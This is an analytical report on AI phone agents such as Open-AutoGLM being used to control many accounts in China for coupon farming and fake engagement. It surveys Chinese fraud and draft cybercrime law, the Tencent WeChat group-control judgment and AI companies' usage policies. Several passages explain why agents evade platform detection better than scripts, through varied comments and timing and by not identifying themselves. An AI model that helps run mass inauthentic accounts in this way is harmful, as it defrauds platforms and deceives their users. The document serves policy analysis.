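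An operator who wants 500 accounts therefore has to get most of them through other people, for example by renting accounts or using stolen identities. This supports a trade in SIM cards, verification codes and ready-made accounts. Chinese officials call such suppliers "black and gray" industries, according to Caixin Global's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026). Fake accounts also make it harder for the state to trace who wrote what, which gives the government a reason to pursue them that is unrelated to shopping.

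The second feature is the size of platform subsidies. On 6 February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen assistant began a Spring Festival campaign of free orders worth 3 billion yuan (more than $400 million). Ma Jun (2026) reported in the newspaper Global Times that users could claim a milk tea by telling Qwen to order one, and that demand briefly crashed the servers. If a promotion gives every new account a 20-yuan coupon, an ordinary customer gains 20 yuan, while an operator with 1,000 accounts gains 20,000 yuan and the platform has paid for 1,000 new customers it didn't get.

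### What the law bans

The fraud law has been in force since 1 December 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of China* (2022). Article 14 forbids people to illegally make, trade, provide or use several kinds of tool:

- equipment that holds many phone cards at once
- equipment or software that fakes a caller's number
- systems that automatically switch between batches of accounts and network addresses
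- platforms that receive or supply verification codes in bulk
- any other equipment or software used for fraud or other illegal acts

Phone and internet companies must look for these tools, block them and report them to the police. The item on switching accounts does not mention fraud, so it could also cover a seller of fake reviews. But the word "illegally" applies to the whole list, and Article 14 does not specify when making or using such a system is legal. A company that switches between its own ten shop accounts probably faces little legal risk.

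Other rules also cover fake engagement. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids businesses from organising fake transactions that help others advertise falsely. A Guangzhou court applied the law's catch-all clause on internet practices to the order-grabbing device for couriers.

In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed a more detailed law, the Draft Law on Cybercrime Prevention and Control. The last column of the table gives the maximum fine for offenders who earned little or nothing. Those who earned more would pay one to ten times their illegal gains, and offenders in serious cases could be detained for up to 15 days.

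| Activity | Proposed rule | Maximum fine on small gains |
|---|---|---|
| Registering accounts in bulk with tools that evade a platform's checks | Banned | 200,000 yuan |
| Holding many accounts that other people registered, without good reason | Banned | 200,000 yuan |
| Making, selling or using tools that control phone cards in bulk | Banned, if done "illegally" | 500,000 yuan |
| Making or selling tools that control accounts or smart devices in bulk | Seller must file with the authorities and record who buys and uses the tool | 500,000 yuan |
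| Using bulk-control software to supply fake comments, reposts or likes | Banned | 500,000 yuan |
| Claiming coupons or subsidies through invented customers or sales | Banned | 500,000 yuan |

The fourth row matters most for phone agents. The ministry chose registration over a ban for tools that control accounts and devices, presumably because app testers and chains of shops need them. Registration would work for a company selling a box of managed phones to known customers, but it would work badly for Open-AutoGLM, which anyone can download without giving a name. If the authorities decided that Z.ai's code had a bulk-control function, the company would have to record the real identity of every user, which it can't do for copies already downloaded.

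It is debatable whether the code has such a function. It can send commands to several phones, but so can the standard Android developer tool it is built on. The draft leaves the details of filing to the ministry and other regulators, who could exempt general-purpose software.

Two other articles would affect agent developers. One forbids anyone to supply add-on software for an internet service without the owner's authorisation, if the software disrupts the service or harms fair dealing among users. This ban might cover an agent that grabs scarce coupons, but should not cover one that orders a single lunch. The other article requires AI providers to detect and block illegal uses of their services, keep records, and report to the authorities, though not to the public.

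As far as the public record shows, none of this is legally binding yet. The legislature had not passed the bill as of February, when NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2026) last updated its status. The ministry stopped taking comments on 2 March and was then processing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Business registration requirement in Law on the Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* (2026).

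Human Rights Watch's *China Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance* (2026) argues that the bill goes far beyond legitimate concerns about crime and would help the authorities trace people's activity across platforms. Someone with a second account may be farming coupons, or may want to discuss an illness or criticise an official without using their own name. Rules that make coupon farming harder will usually make anonymous speech harder too.

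### Tencent's case over WeChat

The best-known judgment on group control came from the Hangzhou Internet Court in 2020. Two companies had developed and run Juketong, a program that businesses bought to market themselves through personal WeChat accounts. China IP Magazine names the two companies as Zhejiang Sodao Network Technology and Hangzhou Juketool Technology. Juketong inserted its own module into WeChat using a tool for modifying Android apps.

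Once inside, Juketong could like friends' posts automatically, send messages in bulk, accept and answer friend requests, and remove dead contacts. It also copied account details, friend lists, comments and payment activity to the defendants' server, according to Rouse's *News & Cases from China* (2020).

The court accepted only part of Tencent's claim to rights in the data. It distinguished WeChat's data as a whole from the data of any single user. Tencent had spent years and a lot of money building up the whole collection, so it could seek compensation from a company whose use damaged that collection. But its agreement with each user gave it only a limited right to use that person's contacts or comments, and it could not claim damages merely because Juketong had collected them.

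Tencent could still ask the court to stop the collection, because the law requires it to keep users' data safe. The court reasoned that users who felt unsafe would lose trust in WeChat, which would hurt Tencent's business.

The court then considered the automation itself. People use personal WeChat accounts to exchange news and keep up with friends. Bulk commercial messages changed that function, disturbed users and put the platform's security, stability and efficiency at risk. The court held that this obstructed a service Tencent lawfully provided and was therefore unfair competition. It ordered the defendants to stop, to repair the effects and to pay 2.6 million yuan (about $370,000) for Tencent's losses and reasonable expenses.

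A phone agent differs from Juketong in ways that would matter in court. It taps the screen from outside the app, so it doesn't need to change WeChat's code. If its developer deletes screenshots after each task, it is also harder to accuse the developer of building a copy of users' contacts. The reasoning about bulk messages applies more easily to phone agents, because it doesn't depend on how the software produces the messages. Someone who used an agent to send the same advertisement from 100 WeChat accounts would be doing much the same thing as Juketong's customers.

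Tencent sued the companies that supplied the software, not the shops that used it. A startup that packages an open phone agent as a WeChat marketing tool could therefore face a similar suit. Z.ai seems less at risk because it released a general tool and told people not to interfere with other systems.

Group control has also led to criminal convictions. BestHub's *China's First Nationwide Case of Illegal WeChat Data Harvesting*, a secondary account, describes a service that offered to clear dead contacts from people's WeChat accounts. Users let the service take over their accounts, and a group-control system messaged all their friends and groups to identify the dead contacts. The operators also copied the QR codes for joining the users' groups and sold them to fraud and gambling rings. A court convicted a defendant named Zhang and seven others of illegally obtaining data from computer systems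 and illegally controlling those systems.

The users in that case had agreed to a cleanup without their friends' consent. A phone agent asked to tidy a contact list would also affect people who had not agreed to it, which is a reason to run it on the user's own machine, or at least to know exactly who operates the server.

### What phone agents change

Older group-control programs follow scripts. A programmer locates the buttons in one app, writes instructions for pressing them, and repairs the script whenever the app's layout changes. A phone agent finds the buttons by looking at the screen, so one model can replace many scripts. According to TechNode's *Zhipu AI open-sources AutoGLM* (2025), AutoGLM supported the main functions of more than 50 popular Chinese apps when Zhipu open-sourced it, including WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and Meituan.

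The model can also respond to what it reads, so an agent could write a different comment under every video. A script posts one of a few prepared comments, which a platform can recognise once they have appeared often enough. The agent's timing would also vary, because it waits for a model to interpret each screen. According to the AI Agent Index, AutoGLM does not appear to identify itself to the apps it operates.

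Agents may not replace scripts soon. A script costs almost nothing to run, while an agent has to send a screenshot to a large model for every tap, and that expense matters when the reward is a coupon worth a few yuan. Agents also fail often, although this is less of a problem for an operator with 500 accounts, who can ignore the 100 on which the agent got stuck, than for an honest user who needs one lunch order to go through.

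AutoGLM hands control to the user at logins and verification codes. This is a more specific obstacle to operating many accounts, because registering accounts consists largely of such steps. However, Z.ai designed the handover for the user's safety, and it protects other companies only in unmodified copies of AutoGLM.

The README for *Open-AutoGLM* explains how to connect phones over a network, list them and choose which one should perform a task. It mentions an example of "batch task execution" and also contains Z.ai's ban on "system interference".

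These two parts of the README don't necessarily conflict. A developer with three test phones needs to tell the program which one to use, and a batch of tasks may all be for one phone. The README neither describes running many accounts nor warns against it, so a reader has to guess whether 50 phones liking the same video would count as "system interference". After the Juketong judgment, a Chinese court could well decide that it does. Z.ai could have removed the doubt with a sentence about fake reviews and likes, like the one it later included in the English terms for its hosted models.

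### How usage rules name the problem

Chinese and Western companies describe this abuse in different words. Alibaba's Chinese user agreement for its Tongyi assistant, from March 2025, forbids users to register accounts maliciously through "frequent" or "bulk" registration. GitHub, the American site where Z.ai published Open-AutoGLM, writes its rules in terms of authenticity. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit fake accounts, "automated inauthentic activity" and "rank abuse", such as software that stars or follows projects automatically.

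Tencent Cloud's *Lighthouse OpenClaw Connector Plugin Service Agreement* (2026), for international customers who link the OpenClaw agent to Tencent's platform, has no clause on bulk accounts. It lists logins, form-filling and changes to account status among the risky actions the agent may take, and makes the customer responsible for all of them.

| Rules | Wording | Whom the rule mainly protects |
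|---|---|---|
| Tongyi user agreement | No frequent or bulk registration | Alibaba |
| Alibaba's English policy | No multiple accounts to "evade restrictions, engage in spam, or coordinate malicious activities" | Alibaba, and possibly others |
| Moonshot's mainland terms | No bulk registration | Moonshot |
| Z.ai's English terms | No manipulation of views, likes or shares | Other platforms and their users |
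| OpenAI's guide for ChatGPT agent | No spam, impersonation, fake storefronts or false reviews; no bypassing of rate limits | The people deceived, and OpenAI |
| GitHub | No fake accounts or automated inauthentic activity; no using GitHub to spread abuse elsewhere | GitHub and other platforms |
| Tencent Cloud | No specific ban; the customer bears the risk of account operations | Tencent |

None of these clauses uses the word *qunkong*, the usual Chinese name for the practice. ByteDance came closer in December 2025, when it said it would restrict what TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) calls "score boosting and incentive farming" by its phone assistant.

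Chinese and Western rules on fake reviews differ mostly in wording. An operator who used 300 accounts to praise a restaurant would break OpenAI's rule because the reviews are false, and Z.ai's because the operator is manipulating engagement. Alibaba, also a Chinese company, uses the Western phrasing in its English policy for foreign readers.

The registration clauses limit how many accounts a person opens with the AI company itself. Somebody could use a single Tongyi account to write comments for 300 Douyin accounts and still comply with the ban on bulk registration. To act against this, Alibaba would have to rely on other clauses, such as its rule against commercial use without permission or its ban on spam. OpenAI's ban on false reviews covers deception wherever it happens, even if the user has only one account and posts only one review.

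Alibaba also goes further than OpenAI's guide in defining a single user. It treats several Tongyi accounts as one user if they share an identity, or if it concludes that one person controls several accounts or devices. If one account breaks the rules, Alibaba can suspend or cancel all of them. It may judge this from behavioural data, and it treats users who can't explain unusual patterns as being in breach. This is a sensible defence against coupon farming, but family members who share a tablet might struggle to prove that they are separate users.

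OpenAI's guide has no clause specifically on political influence campaigns, but a campaign run through invented people would break its rules on impersonation and on concealing the role of AI. Chinese developers address such campaigns mainly through their bans on political content, which apply regardless of how many accounts a person has.

### Reported cases and enforcement

Few reports describe people using phone agents this way. 前沿哨所's *AI Account Automation* (2025) summarises a post from the Chinese programmers' forum Linux.do. The post dates from no later than ten days after TechNode reported AutoGLM's open release. The poster combined AutoGLM with other models to manage accounts on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and built a visual control panel to make up for AutoGLM's weakness at running several processes at once. The work reportedly took one hour a day.

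This short summary of an anonymous post is weak evidence of abuse, and it gives neither the number of accounts nor what they published. The poster may have been a small business with a few genuine accounts. The post does suggest that people saw the possibility of controlling many accounts almost immediately, and that the released software needed extra work before it could do this well. The AI Agent Index found no known incidents involving AutoGLM by the end of 2025, but this kind of abuse is meant to look like ordinary customer activity, so few incidents would become public.

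Evidence that the rules work is no better, since the usage policies contain no enforcement figures. The two WeChat cases show that lawsuits and police can shut down a supplier, but both involved older software from an identifiable company or group. When an operator uses a downloaded agent, there may be no supplier to sue except Z.ai.

Platforms can detect some automation. Tencent suggested that WeChat's existing security controls logged out users of the Doubao phone. If so, the controls caught customers who had bought a phone in a shop and were using their own accounts, which is little evidence of how well they catch someone with 500 rented accounts. Tencent has not published with its rules the two figures outsiders would need to judge that: the share of group-controlled accounts that its systems find, and the share of blocked accounts that belong to ordinary users.
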